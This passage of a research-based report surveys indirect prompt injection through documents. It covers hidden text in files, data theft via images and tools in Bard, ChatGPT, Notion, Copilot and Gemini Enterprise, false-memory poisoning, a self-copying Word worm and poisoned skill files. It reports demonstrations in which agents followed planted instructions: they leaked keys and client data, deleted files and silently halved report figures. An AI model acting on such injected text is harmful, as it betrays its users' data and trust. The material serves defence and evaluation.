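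Thienpreecha and Subramanian also found that a simple model using only the extracted text scored perfectly, but it relied partly on marker words that their generator had inserted in the injected files. They removed those markers before training their main detector. They don't claim that the detector's results carry over to real documents or to attackers who adapt to it, since every file came from their own generator.

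### Hidden text in ordinary files

Ordinary files often contain hidden text, so its presence alone is weak evidence of an attack. Li examined 2,229 real files from a public research collection and national open-data sites. Of the 312 presentations, 71% had speaker notes, which a slide show doesn't display but many extractors read. Hidden text appeared in 7% of Word documents and hidden sheets in 6% of spreadsheets. In another 7% of spreadsheets, a displayed value differed materially from the stored one, usually for the same reason as in the budget example. Rates may differ in companies' private files, but there is no obvious reason to think businesses rarely use speaker notes.

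The presence of notes is therefore almost no evidence that a presentation is hostile. Suppose that one presentation in a thousand is hostile and that every hostile one hides its content in the notes. A presentation with notes would then have about a 1 in 710 chance of being hostile, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a presentation chosen at random. A filter that blocked every presentation with notes would mostly block harmless ones.

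Hidden text is a much stronger signal in PDFs. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner for the structures behind their 25 mechanisms and ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. It found structures associated with hidden text in 0.48% of the web files and 0.11% of the papers. Other warning signs were more common. In 6.8% of the papers, the fonts lacked information that extractors need to identify characters reliably. They examined 30 of these findings, and all were harmless, mostly by-products of academic typesetting software.

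Text that is both hidden and addressed to a language model is even more suspicious, but its purpose varies. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) collected real examples from CVs, papers, theses and web pages. Most of those in CVs were requests for a favourable verdict on the candidate. One academic paper had a hidden request meant to reveal whether a reviewer had used an AI to write the review, and a thesis had one that seemed intended to spoil any automated summary.

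*Beyond the Editing Canvas* sensibly proposes that software could raise an alert whenever a rare construction appears, but for common ones should check whether the content fits its role in the document. This would probably require extractors to label each passage with its source. A model could then use a speaker note in a summary, as many users would want, without presenting it as slide content.

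### Rebuilding the human view

The most direct remedy is to give the model the text that a person would see. Li wrote Prism to do this, replacing the usual extractor with software that follows Office's display rules. Prism leaves out text that the default view hides, includes the footers that belong to a page, and applies number formats, so the budget total reaches the model as 1,000. Extracting only the body of a document would lose visible footers, such as the one with the pump's pressure limit.

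Prism can do most of this without rendering the page, because the specification determines which text is visible and how each number appears. The specification doesn't fully determine where text boxes end up, and different programs can lay out the same file differently. In those cases, Prism renders the document with two programs, has an image-reading model transcribe each result, and compares the transcriptions. If they differ, it marks the passage as ambiguous.

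Prism recovered what a person would see in all five of Li's attacks. Li then generated 28 more hostile documents with different values, wording and hiding places. Three current models were misled in all 84 answers when they read text from a standard extractor, and in none when they read text from Prism. In a separate test of 26 slide layouts, 14 had a single clear reading order, and Prism recovered it for all of them.

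The part that works without rendering takes about 0.5 milliseconds per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown. Rendering takes about 12 seconds. In Li's sample, about 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations contained text boxes or similar elements that could require rendering. At those rates, processing one file at a time would take about 42 minutes for 1,000 Word documents and more than three hours for 1,000 presentations.

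These results are promising, but they come from the designer's own tests. The 28 extra documents used only the kinds of divergence that Prism's faster part was built to handle, so they don't show how it would fare against an attacker who had studied it. That part doesn't yet cover charts in Excel or the contents of PowerPoint slides. Li also leaves two problems to future work: text whose visibility depends on how a program draws the page, and visible text that might influence the model doing the transcription. A Prism user who wants a summary of hidden material, such as a spreadsheet's hidden sheets, would need another way to supply it.

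### Rendering pages as images

A provider could turn every page into an image and have the model read the images instead of extracted text. Invisible text would then never reach the model. Liu and Ming think this is the strongest defence against split-view PDFs, provided the service applies it consistently.

With one-page PDFs, none of the 25 mechanisms worked in Gemini's web chat, although 12 had worked through Google's API. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages to the same documents. Still none worked at 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120. The service appeared to have switched from images to extracted text without telling the user. The researchers suggest cost as a likely reason, but they could not see inside the system.

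Images are more expensive to process than text. Anthropic says a three-page PDF on Amazon's Bedrock platform uses about 1,000 tokens as text alone and about 7,000 with page images included. Li estimates that extracting text is about a hundred times cheaper than rendering a document and having a model read the result. Text extraction also preserves a spreadsheet's cells and tables, which makes the data easier to search and analyse.

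Adding page images to the extracted text gives less protection than replacing the text with images. OpenAI's API lets developers choose how detailed the page images are, but it includes the extracted text at every setting. Images also offer no protection against an instruction that is visible on page 40 of a contract, where a busy manager may never look.

### Comparing the two views

A company that can't replace its extractor can check the output instead. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first looks for passages in a PDF or web page that resemble instructions to a language model. It then renders the part of the page where each passage should appear and uses optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in that image. If OCR doesn't find the words, the tool reports them as hidden. The check doesn't depend on how the author hid them.

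Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all false alarms, a rate of about 0.09%. It detected the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents known to contain them. But Murray had found most of those documents by searching the web for well-known phrases, and the tool looks for text similar to a list of such phrases, so it may do worse on unfamiliar wording. It also doesn't detect altered facts, because they don't resemble instructions. Checking an average conference paper took 68 seconds on a laptop.

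Prism has a checking mode that also covers altered facts. It compares an extractor's output with the reconstructed human view and reports hidden additions, omissions, changed values and some changes of order. Li recommends this mode for coding agents, which choose their own tools for reading files. The mode flagged five of 193 harmless documents, or 2.6%. Several of the five had real divergences that no attacker had put there, such as text outside the visible area of a slide.

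For large numbers of PDFs, Liu and Ming suggest using their scanner to choose which files to examine more closely. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per file because it inspects the structure without rendering anything, whereas rendering the pages and applying OCR took more than 20 seconds on the same computer. The scanner recognised all 25 mechanisms, but its rules were written for those mechanisms, and it does not cover invisible Unicode characters. The researchers advise against blocking files on its findings alone because it flagged many harmless papers for their fonts.

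Customers can also test a service whose workings they can't see. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* found that systems responded consistently to the same set of test files, and suggests rerunning such a set to detect changes in extraction. After each product update, a company could upload a harmless spreadsheet like the one in the budget example and check whether its assistant still reports the total its employees see.

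## How a hostile document can lead to stolen data

An altered figure causes harm as soon as the manager believes it, but data theft also requires the manager's data to travel from the agent to the attacker. Security researchers call this step exfiltration. Since 2023, they have shown that a single document can cause it in products from Google, OpenAI and Notion.

### The three conditions for theft

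*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent can communicate externally if it has any way to send data out of its system, such as a web request or an email. The manager's assistant has all three if it can search the manager's email, read the supplier's contract and open web pages.

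An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads material the attacker can write, the agent can access the data, and the data can leave the system. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft, even if the instruction completely deceives the model. For example, an assistant without access to the manager's email can't reveal the rival bids in it. If the assistant can read the bids but has no way to send them outside the system, the supplier learns nothing, even if the assistant follows the supplier's instruction exactly.

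An agent with all three capabilities can leak data, but the capabilities alone don't determine how likely that is, because the model must also follow the instruction. Willison claims only a "very good chance" that it will, since a model can respond differently each time. More recent agents resist far more often, as the tests of Claude Code in July 2026 showed.

In 2023, Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* described such attacks as inevitable wherever a system combines private data with untrusted input. His 2025 post adds a third condition, a way to send the data out. It lists 17 affected products and features, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route that let data out.

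Each condition covers more than its name suggests. Private data includes the conversation itself, even if the user has connected no accounts. Untrusted content includes a trusted colleague's document if a contractor has added a paragraph to it. Exits can be hard to recognise, and the most common one in the published cases is an image. When an answer includes an image stored on the web, the user's app requests it from a server without anyone clicking anything or sending a message. That request can carry private data to whoever runs the server.

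One tool can also supply all three capabilities. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It could read private code and public problem reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes. A vendor can block the ways data can leave its own product, but it can't protect users who combine tools from several makers. Schneier remarks in *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* that having all three capabilities is "basically the point of AI agents", so giving one up would make an agent less useful.

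### Harms that need no exit

Even if the manager's company blocks every way for data to leave, a hostile contract can still do damage inside the company. An assistant with permission to change files could delete the rival bids or alter a price in a comparison table. It could also copy the injected instruction into the next Word document it drafts, where another employee's assistant might read it. An assistant that can only write text could still leave out the penalty clause. The supplier might profit more from any of these attacks than from reading the bids.

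Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attacks on assistants powered by Google's Gemini, delivered through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The consequences included data theft, spam, phishing, disinformation and streaming video of the user without approval. HiddenLayer, a security company, had earlier used instructions in documents or emails to make Gemini for Workspace show phishing links, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. In a phishing attack, users may hand over the data themselves, so blocking the agent's own web requests would not be enough to prevent theft.

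The injected instruction can even arrive in a file that the victim's own company produced. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* describes a customer who puts an instruction in their own account details. An employee later receives a customer list that includes those details and analyses it with NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with a set of sources. The instruction could make NotebookLM show the employee false information or leak data by loading an image. Blocking the image would prevent the leak but not the false information.

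Removing access to private data has a similar limit, since the agent could still mislead its user or send spam. Removing untrusted content would stop all of these harms, because no injected instruction would reach the model. But that is the hardest condition to remove from a document assistant, because the manager wants it to read a contract that the supplier wrote.

### Bard, ChatGPT, Notion and Gemini Enterprise

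Google gave its assistant Bard access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs in 2023. Johann Rehberger soon showed that a shared Google Doc could be used to steal data, which Willison called the first reported injection attack on this feature. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a user bringing the hostile document into a chat with Bard. The document's instructions made Bard reveal earlier text from the same conversation by loading an image. Google already limited the sites from which Bard could load images, but the allowed sites included one where Rehberger could collect the data.

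The user's chat with Bard had to involve the document, but the user did not have to ask for the document, because anyone can share a Google Doc with someone who doesn't expect it. Rehberger reported the problem on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a month later that it had fixed it, but did not explain how. Bard still displayed images, and the list of permitted sites had not changed, so Rehberger inferred that Google was now filtering out attempts to put data in an image's address.

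By August 2025, connectors had made much more data available to steal with a hostile file. The security company Zenity gave the name AgentFlayer to Bargury's attack on ChatGPT. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a user who has connected Google Drive uploads a document from an untrusted source and asks for a summary. ChatGPT then finds access keys (codes that let one program use another) in the Drive and leaks them through an image.

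The researchers' first attempt failed because OpenAI's software checks an image's address before loading the image, and it rejected theirs. Their second attempt succeeded because it used an address that the check accepted. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that OpenAI quickly fixed the specific weakness. The attack could leak only small amounts of data, not whole documents, but an access key is short and may open a system that holds far more. Zenity Labs warns that the same method could reach other connected services, such as SharePoint and GitHub, though its written demonstration covers only Google Drive.

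In September 2025 the workplace app Notion released version 3.0, whose agents could draft documents, update databases and search the web. Willison's *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* relayed a report by Abi Raghuram of an attack on it one day after the release. The attack used a PDF with hidden text, which The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes as a fake customer feedback report that the user uploads and asks the agent to summarise. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, collected the names of client companies and the revenue from each, then sent them out through its web search tool. Because the agent made the outside request itself, a restriction on images would not have prevented the theft.

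The Decoder's article defines the "lethal trifecta" as LLM agents, tool access and long-term memory, which differs from Willison's definition. A single user request was enough to start and finish the attack, so it did not require long-term memory.

Notion responded on 22 September. It had extended its detection of injections to cover more patterns, including ones in attached files. Users now had to approve suspicious or model-generated links before an agent opened them, and administrators could turn off agents' web access entirely. The controls on links and web access are more dependable than the detection because they don't require software to recognise the attacker's wording. Notion also warns customers that smaller models may be more vulnerable and that no system offers perfect protection.

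Noma Security discovered GeminiJack, an attack on Gemini Enterprise, and published its account on 8 December 2025. Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, answers questions by searching the sources that a company has connected to it, so the attack needed no upload. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the attacker could put instructions in a Google Doc, a calendar event or an email. When an employee ran a routine search that retrieved the hostile item, Gemini also followed the attacker's instruction to search the connected data for sensitive terms. An image in the answer then sent the results to the attacker.

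This attack could reach everything in Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other connected sources that Gemini was authorised to search. Noma reported it in June 2025, and Google resolved it by November. Besides blocking the route the stolen data took out, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, its platform for building search tools, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two products. But Noma's Sasi Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the fix would withstand a variation on the attack.

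Researchers were still finding new ways to extract data in 2026. Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Images in the displayed message could carry data to an attacker, even though the message went only to the user. In another case, researchers extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude. Anthropic fixed this by preventing Claude's web-fetching tool from following links found in fetched pages.

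### Files as carriers and files as targets

In the attack on ChatGPT, one file carried the instruction and other files held the keys. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the instruction came by email and files were only a target. Aim Labs, a security research group, created a working version in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that the attacker only had to send an employee a text email with no attachment. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. It then put sensitive details from its context into the address of an image, which the employee's app loaded automatically.

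The Bard demonstration reversed these roles, with a file as the carrier and a conversation as the target. Protecting targets and blocking carriers are separate tasks. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* mentions two settings that Microsoft customers could use. One marks sensitive files with data-protection labels, which can help whichever carrier an attacker uses. The other makes Copilot ignore external emails, which blocks that carrier but would not stop a hostile contract in SharePoint. Screening uploaded files would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack arrived by email.

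Microsoft had three defences: a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which images could load. EchoLeak got past all three. As with Bard, the list of permitted sites was too broad. Such a list protects data only if none of the permitted services will pass the data on to someone else. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything, and published an advisory on 11 June.

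Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. This is hard to reconcile with the Bard demonstration, which did the same in 2023, or with *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), which describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Willison also considered Aim Labs' new term for the mechanism, "LLM Scope Violation", unnecessary. A better reason to call EchoLeak new is that the employee never had to open the hostile email or show it to Copilot.

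### What "zero-click" means

The term "zero-click" usually describes an attack that succeeds without the victim clicking a link or opening a file. Researchers and journalists have applied it to AgentFlayer, EchoLeak and GeminiJack, but in each case the user did something that started the attack.

| Case | User's contact with the hostile item | What started the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | Brought a Google Doc into the chat | Bard reading the document |
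| ChatGPT, in Zenity Labs' account | Uploaded a document | A request to summarise it |
| ChatGPT, in press reports | None; the attacker shared a document | A question about a meeting |
| Notion | Uploaded a PDF | A request to summarise it |
| EchoLeak | None; the attacker sent an email | A question to Copilot about work |
| GeminiJack | None; the attacker shared or sent an item | A routine search |

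Accounts of AgentFlayer differ on what the victim has to do. Zenity Labs, which discovered the attack, writes that the victim never clicks on anything, but concludes that the user only has to upload a file. By "0-click" it seems to mean that no further click is necessary after the upload. TechSpot calls AgentFlayer a true "zero-click" threat and says that an attacker could simply share the document. The Decoder also reports that victims did not have to act, but in its example a request about a recent meeting triggers the hidden instruction.

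The shared-file version of the attack is plausible because ChatGPT can search shared files, but it works only if the search retrieves the hostile document in response to an unrelated question. An uploaded document reaches the model directly. Zenity Labs' written account demonstrates only the upload version, so it provides little evidence of how often sharing alone would work.

Accounts of GeminiJack differ in a similar way. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* states the attack required no user interaction, whereas SC Media explains that the victim's search triggered it. Reddy and Gujral also say EchoLeak needs no user interaction, but they assume the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

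Warning employees about files from strangers may reduce the risk if an attack depends on an upload. The warning doesn't help when an ordinary question is enough to trigger the attack, because the employee never chose the hostile file and may not know it exists. The company would then have to control what the assistant's search can retrieve, or what the assistant can do afterwards.

Some agents start without a question from the user. ChatGPT has message-triggered tasks, and Notion's agents can run on a schedule or when a specific event occurs. An attack on such an agent might require no action by the user at the time, which would fit the label much better. None of the cases in the table demonstrated such an attack.

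### Demonstrations and known attacks

All the cases in the table were demonstrations by security researchers, and the accounts identify no victims. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft had no evidence of real exploitation of EchoLeak, and according to Aim Labs, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classes GeminiJack as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. Yet the same page's assessment of another news article describes the flaw as having directly caused harm by leaking corporate information, which shows how easily a successful demonstration can be reported as a theft.

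A lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because users may notice little when these attacks happen. A victim of EchoLeak might have seen only a broken image. A vendor's statement is better evidence than a lack of customer reports, since the vendor may have records of what its systems did, but Microsoft's reported statement includes no explanation of how the company reached its conclusion.

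Researchers at Google and Forcepoint have found attackers using indirect prompt injection against production AI systems, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, May 2026). The reported results include stolen data and credentials. However, the article groups web pages, documents and emails together, so it does not establish that anyone has stolen data through a shared or uploaded file.

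### Leakage from instructional documents

A demonstration shows only that an attack can work. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed through README files, which explain how to install and use software. When a developer asks an agent to install a program, the agent reads the README and carries out the steps. Unlike the supplier's contract, which has no legitimate reason to direct the manager's assistant, a README consists largely of directions, so an agent can't ignore every instruction in it. The researchers call this the Trusted Executor Dilemma.

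The researchers collected READMEs from 500 GitHub projects, divided evenly among five programming languages. One annotator inserted a harmful instruction into the setup or requirements section of each file, and two others checked whether it looked plausible there. The main tests used Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, with access to files, a command line and the network. For each experiment, the researchers averaged the results from three random draws of 200 files. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent sent the correct private file to an outside server that they controlled.

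By this strict criterion, the attack success rate reached 85% in some conditions. That was the highest rate for a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, so it is not an estimate for current agents. Smaller tests, with only seven trials per condition, suggest that the success rate depended heavily on the requested action. When the instruction was in the README itself, the agent uploaded the file in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one. Kao and colleagues think the agent had learned to treat email as risky without applying the same caution to equivalent file operations. The agent also carried out a deletion command in six of seven trials. An attacker could use deletion to remove traces of a theft, or to destroy files without needing a way to send data out.

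The researchers also tried three other agent systems. All of them attempted to follow the injected instructions, but only Anthropic's agent completed the theft. OpenDevin found the private file and issued a command to copy it to the attacker, but the command failed because OpenDevin ran in an isolated environment that blocked outgoing traffic. This illustrates Willison's argument, since the injected instruction misled the model but the model could not send the data out.

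A separate simulation tested four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 150 trials each and found attack success rates of 46% to 79%. These rates are not comparable with the 85%, because an attempt counted as successful once the agent called a function that would have leaked data, even if no data left. They are far above the 0 to 2% that Ye and colleagues found for most models summarising web pages. The two studies used different models and criteria, but the task may also explain part of the gap, since an agent installing software is supposed to follow the instructions it reads and an agent summarising a page has no reason to.

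Human readers also missed the harmful instructions, which were in plain view. Fifteen students at a European university each reviewed three READMEs and marked sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. None identified an injected instruction as suspicious. In about 7% of the 45 reviews, the participant said that something seemed vaguely inappropriate or dangerous but did not find the cause. The researchers had asked for a review of clarity to imitate how developers normally read documentation. Reviewers looking for security problems might do better, but Kao and colleagues leave that test to future work.

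## Injected instructions that outlast the document

In the demonstrated thefts, the attacker got the data while the assistant was answering a single question. If the manager's assistant leaves the penalty clause out of one summary, the manager may regret signing the contract for years, but the assistant itself has not changed. Once the manager closes the conversation and deletes the file, the supplier has no further influence over the assistant. A hostile document can also have effects on the assistant that last longer.

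An injection persists when its effect on the assistant outlasts the session or the file. For example, the contract might lead the assistant to write a note that the supplier has a new bank account, and then to pay an invoice into that account a month later. An injection propagates when the assistant copies it into new files, such as when it puts the supplier's instruction into a memo that a colleague's assistant later reads. A false note can persist without spreading, but an instruction that spreads also persists because the copies remain after someone deletes the original.

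### False memories

Many assistants have a memory, a store of short notes about the user that software adds to the context of later conversations. In some products the model writes the notes by calling a tool, and in others a separate program extracts them from the conversation. Either way, a note that came from a document can appear in a later conversation without that document.

Pulipaka and colleagues studied whether a document can plant a false memory about the user. For the attack to work, the assistant must save the false memory while processing the document, the memory system must retrieve it in a later conversation, and the model must act on it. The attacker controls only the document and can't see the memory store or take part in the later conversation.

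To test the first stage, the researchers used 700 pairs, each containing a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including legal filings, news articles and code. The false memories concerned matters such as the user's preferences or beliefs in 500 pairs, and an agent's actions, such as where to send files, in the other 200. An automated search produced a reusable attack that could carry any of these memories. For the later stages, the researchers stored 400 false memories alongside harmless ones and began new sessions without the document. Half of the new requests were on a topic related to the false memory.

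The table shows the results when the model wrote its own notes. The last column covers only sessions in which the memory system retrieved the false memory for a related request.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false memory about agent actions | Acted on a retrieved memory in an agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
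| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

When a separate program wrote the notes, it saved fewer false memories in every comparison, but the rates still reached 86.4%. The memory system retrieved the false memory for 90% to 98% of later requests on a related topic, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. A false note about a supplier's bank account would therefore tend to appear when the manager was about to pay that supplier.

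The whole attack succeeds less often than any one stage. Claude saved 6.5% of the false memories about agent actions, the system retrieved 94% of such memories for related requests, and Claude acted on 60% of those. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 4%. Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues report overall rates of 3% to 66% for related agent tasks and 41% to 73.9% for related conversations about preferences and beliefs. For unrelated requests, the overall rate was never above 5%.

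These figures are for an attack that the researchers had optimised. A simpler attack from earlier work made the two GPT models save a false memory less than 5% of the time and never worked on Claude, but it succeeded between 37% and 79% of the time on the other three models. The researchers also took 25 attacks that had already worked and tried them on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, where 24 worked on each. This confirms that the products were vulnerable, but it doesn't show how often an attack would work on them, because the researchers had selected successful attacks.

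The surrounding software also affected the results. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a memory setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, but Claude still resisted most memories about agent actions in more permissive setups. Pulipaka and colleagues think Claude's resistance may come from its safety training.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested newer models in November. Each model acted as an office assistant for 60 simulated sessions, handling details such as suppliers' bank accounts, and read documents containing 150 planted items. A request that depended on the planted item came between one and 40 sessions later. With no defence, planted items led to a wrong action in 93% of cases for Llama 4 Maverick, 43% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Three models from OpenAI and Google fell in between. Motwani used simple texts that did not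 adapt to the model, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

The five commercial models in this test were much better at rejecting orders than false statements. They saved something from 34 of 290 documents that gave blunt orders (12%), but from 132 of 250 that stated the false detail plainly (53%). A plain statement that a supplier has changed banks looks like ordinary business correspondence. Screening software has the same difficulty. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a screening step refused none of 360 false memories, which contained no instructions for it to detect.

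### Defences for memory

Pulipaka and colleagues added a rule against forming memories from injections in outside content to the model's standing instructions. The rule stopped the attack completely on Gemini, but GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. An automatically refined version reduced the rate to 6.2% or less on every model. When the researchers adapted the attack to the refined rule, the rate rose to 64.6% on Kimi and 15.2% on GPT-5.5 but remained at zero on Claude and Gemini. Marking outside text as untrusted worked well on four models but poorly on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. A defence tested on one model may therefore fail when a company switches to another.

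Motwani compared two ways of using provenance. In the first, software labelled each memory as trusted or untrusted and showed the model the label, but did not restrict how the model used the memory. Planted items succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on four models, 15% on GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% on Llama. In the second, the software also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory could not start a payment unless the user confirmed it. No planted items succeeded on five of the models, and 4.7% succeeded on Llama, all because the simulated user had confirmed them. This user wrongly approved one false detail in ten. When the user wrongly approved half, Llama's rate rose to 15.3%.

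Enforcement made the assistant less convenient, because genuine suppliers also email new bank details. With no attacker present, the share of requests it completed correctly without involving the user fell from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. The user typically had to confirm each legitimate outside detail once, and the software then treated it as the user's own.

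According to Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026), Microsoft 365 Copilot uses classifiers to find and remove injected instructions before anything enters memory, and another check compares explicit memory updates with what the user asked for. The post gives no figures for how often these checks fail. It also describes a hypothetical attack, based on real reports from Rehberger and two other researchers, that someone monitoring the assistant only while it reads the document would miss. A user opens a shared document and nothing happens. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the document's hidden instruction, and the assistant changes its memory.

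### The Copilot for Word case

Håkon Måløy, a data scientist and one of the researchers Microsoft credited, demonstrated that injected instructions can spread from one document to another through Copilot for Word. Måløy's blog post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 28 July 2026) gives the example of an employee who uses a downloaded market analysis as source material for a financial report. Copilot treats hidden instructions in the analysis as part of the employee's request. It changes figures in the report and hides a copy of the instructions in it. When a colleague uses that report as a source for another document, this can happen again, even if the original analysis no longer exists.

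In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report without telling the user, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. The user did not have to select the hostile file, because Copilot could also find it while searching the user's OneDrive for relevant material.

Måløy calls these instructions a worm, the term for software that copies itself from one computer to another. Researchers had already demonstrated a worm, Morris II, that spread between AI email assistants. Måløy believes he has given one of the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through documents in a mainstream office suite, and Willison (2026) had not seen hidden text in a document copy itself before. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) explains that the worm can spread through normal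 document sharing, without macros (small programs inside documents) or conventional malware. But it spreads only if people keep using Copilot on affected files. Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* points out that Måløy did not show that opening or sharing a file is enough to activate the instructions.

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos and the exact wording, and proposed to wait 90 days before publishing. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and released a redesigned editing feature on 3 April. On 9 April, Måløy verified that the redesign blocked the original wording, but he reproduced the attack the same day with a different task, and Microsoft opened a second case. In June, the company asked him to delay publication until 15 July.

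On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5 as its second mitigation. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6. According to TechRadar, he then offered Microsoft two more weeks. The attack still worked when he published, 144 days after his first report.

Måløy published anyway, arguing that organisations could not reduce a risk they did not know about and that secrecy would give them no extra protection. The affected workflows were already in wide use, and Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, put Copilot's paid seats at 30 million. Måløy described the class of attack but withheld the wording of the instructions, which was a reasonable compromise. Customers needed to know that a report could carry the attack, but they did not need a working example to act on the warning.

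Microsoft told The Register, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher." It added that it uses safeguards at several points and continues to strengthen them, but gave no date for a complete fix. The statement is compatible with Måløy's account if "findings" means the particular attacks he submitted. In a passage from his post quoted in jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026), Måløy acknowledges that each fix blocked the reported wordings and made the attack harder to reproduce. The general weakness remained, he writes, because Copilot still had to read the source document to judge whether it was hostile.

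Neither Microsoft nor Måløy appears to have announced a fix for the whole class since then. Gridinsoft found no evidence in Måløy's report that anyone had used the attack against a real organisation.

Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, review them before attaching them, and check what Copilot produces before sharing it. The last step is probably the most useful, because someone reading the market analysis in Word won't see the hidden text, but an employee who compares the finished report with the company's accounts could notice that every figure has halved.

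### Skill files in Copilot Cowork

A skill, like a README, is meant to instruct an agent. In Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer office tasks, a skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for a particular job, and sometimes scripts and reference material. Cowork stores skills in the user's OneDrive and loads each one when needed.

*When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration by the security company Altered Security. The fictional victim, a finance chief, had a skill that summarised newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning. The attacker used phishing to gain access to the victim's OneDrive and then replaced the skill's instructions. The next time the victim ran the skill, it produced the usual summary but also collected personal data from the emails, including a password and a credit card number, and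 saved it to OneDrive, where the attacker could read it.

This counts as indirect prompt injection, but the agent was following a file it was meant to follow, not mistaking information for a command. The problem was that the wrong person had changed the file. The company therefore has to control who can edit a skill and notice when someone does. Heil recommends treating skills like program code, with an owner, reviews and a record of changes.

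The attack is also harder than sending someone a contract, because the attacker must first break into the victim's storage. That access did not include Gmail, so the attacker used the agent to get data from there. According to Heil, the speaker said the attack had worked for about two months and had taken much trial and error, and that Microsoft was introducing further data protection in Cowork.

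An attacker can poison a skill without a break-in. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork exfiltrates files* describes an attack that began with a poisoned skill and made Cowork email its own user. With or without a break-in, the instructions can take effect every time the user runs the skill, until someone restores or deletes the file.

### Cleaning up after the file is gone

Suppose the manager's company discovers in May that a contract it received in March was hostile, and deletes it. By then the assistant may have saved notes about it, a search index may contain its text, and employees may have drafted other documents from it. The company has to find and deal with all of these. Keeping a copy of the contract where no agent can read it helps investigators search for the same passages elsewhere.

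Memories are hard to trace because assistants often store a summary of what they read instead of the original text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how summarizing can remove the hostile wording and the record of its source but keep the part that triggers a later action. A search for sentences from the contract would then find nothing. In Motwani's experiment, a keyword filter on new memories made no difference for any model, because only the model's own notes persisted.

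The remedy has to be in place before the attack. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes that any note an agent derives from untrusted content should also be labelled untrusted. If the label also names the source, as in Motwani's system, the company can withdraw the contract and remove everything it influenced. Motwani found that this works only if the record of the source is preserved when the agent takes notes. Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in audit logs, and administrators can search for and remove AI-related data. Microsoft describes a complete trail from source document to memory to later behaviour as a goal, so investigators may still have to use dates to work out which updates were made after Copilot read the contract.

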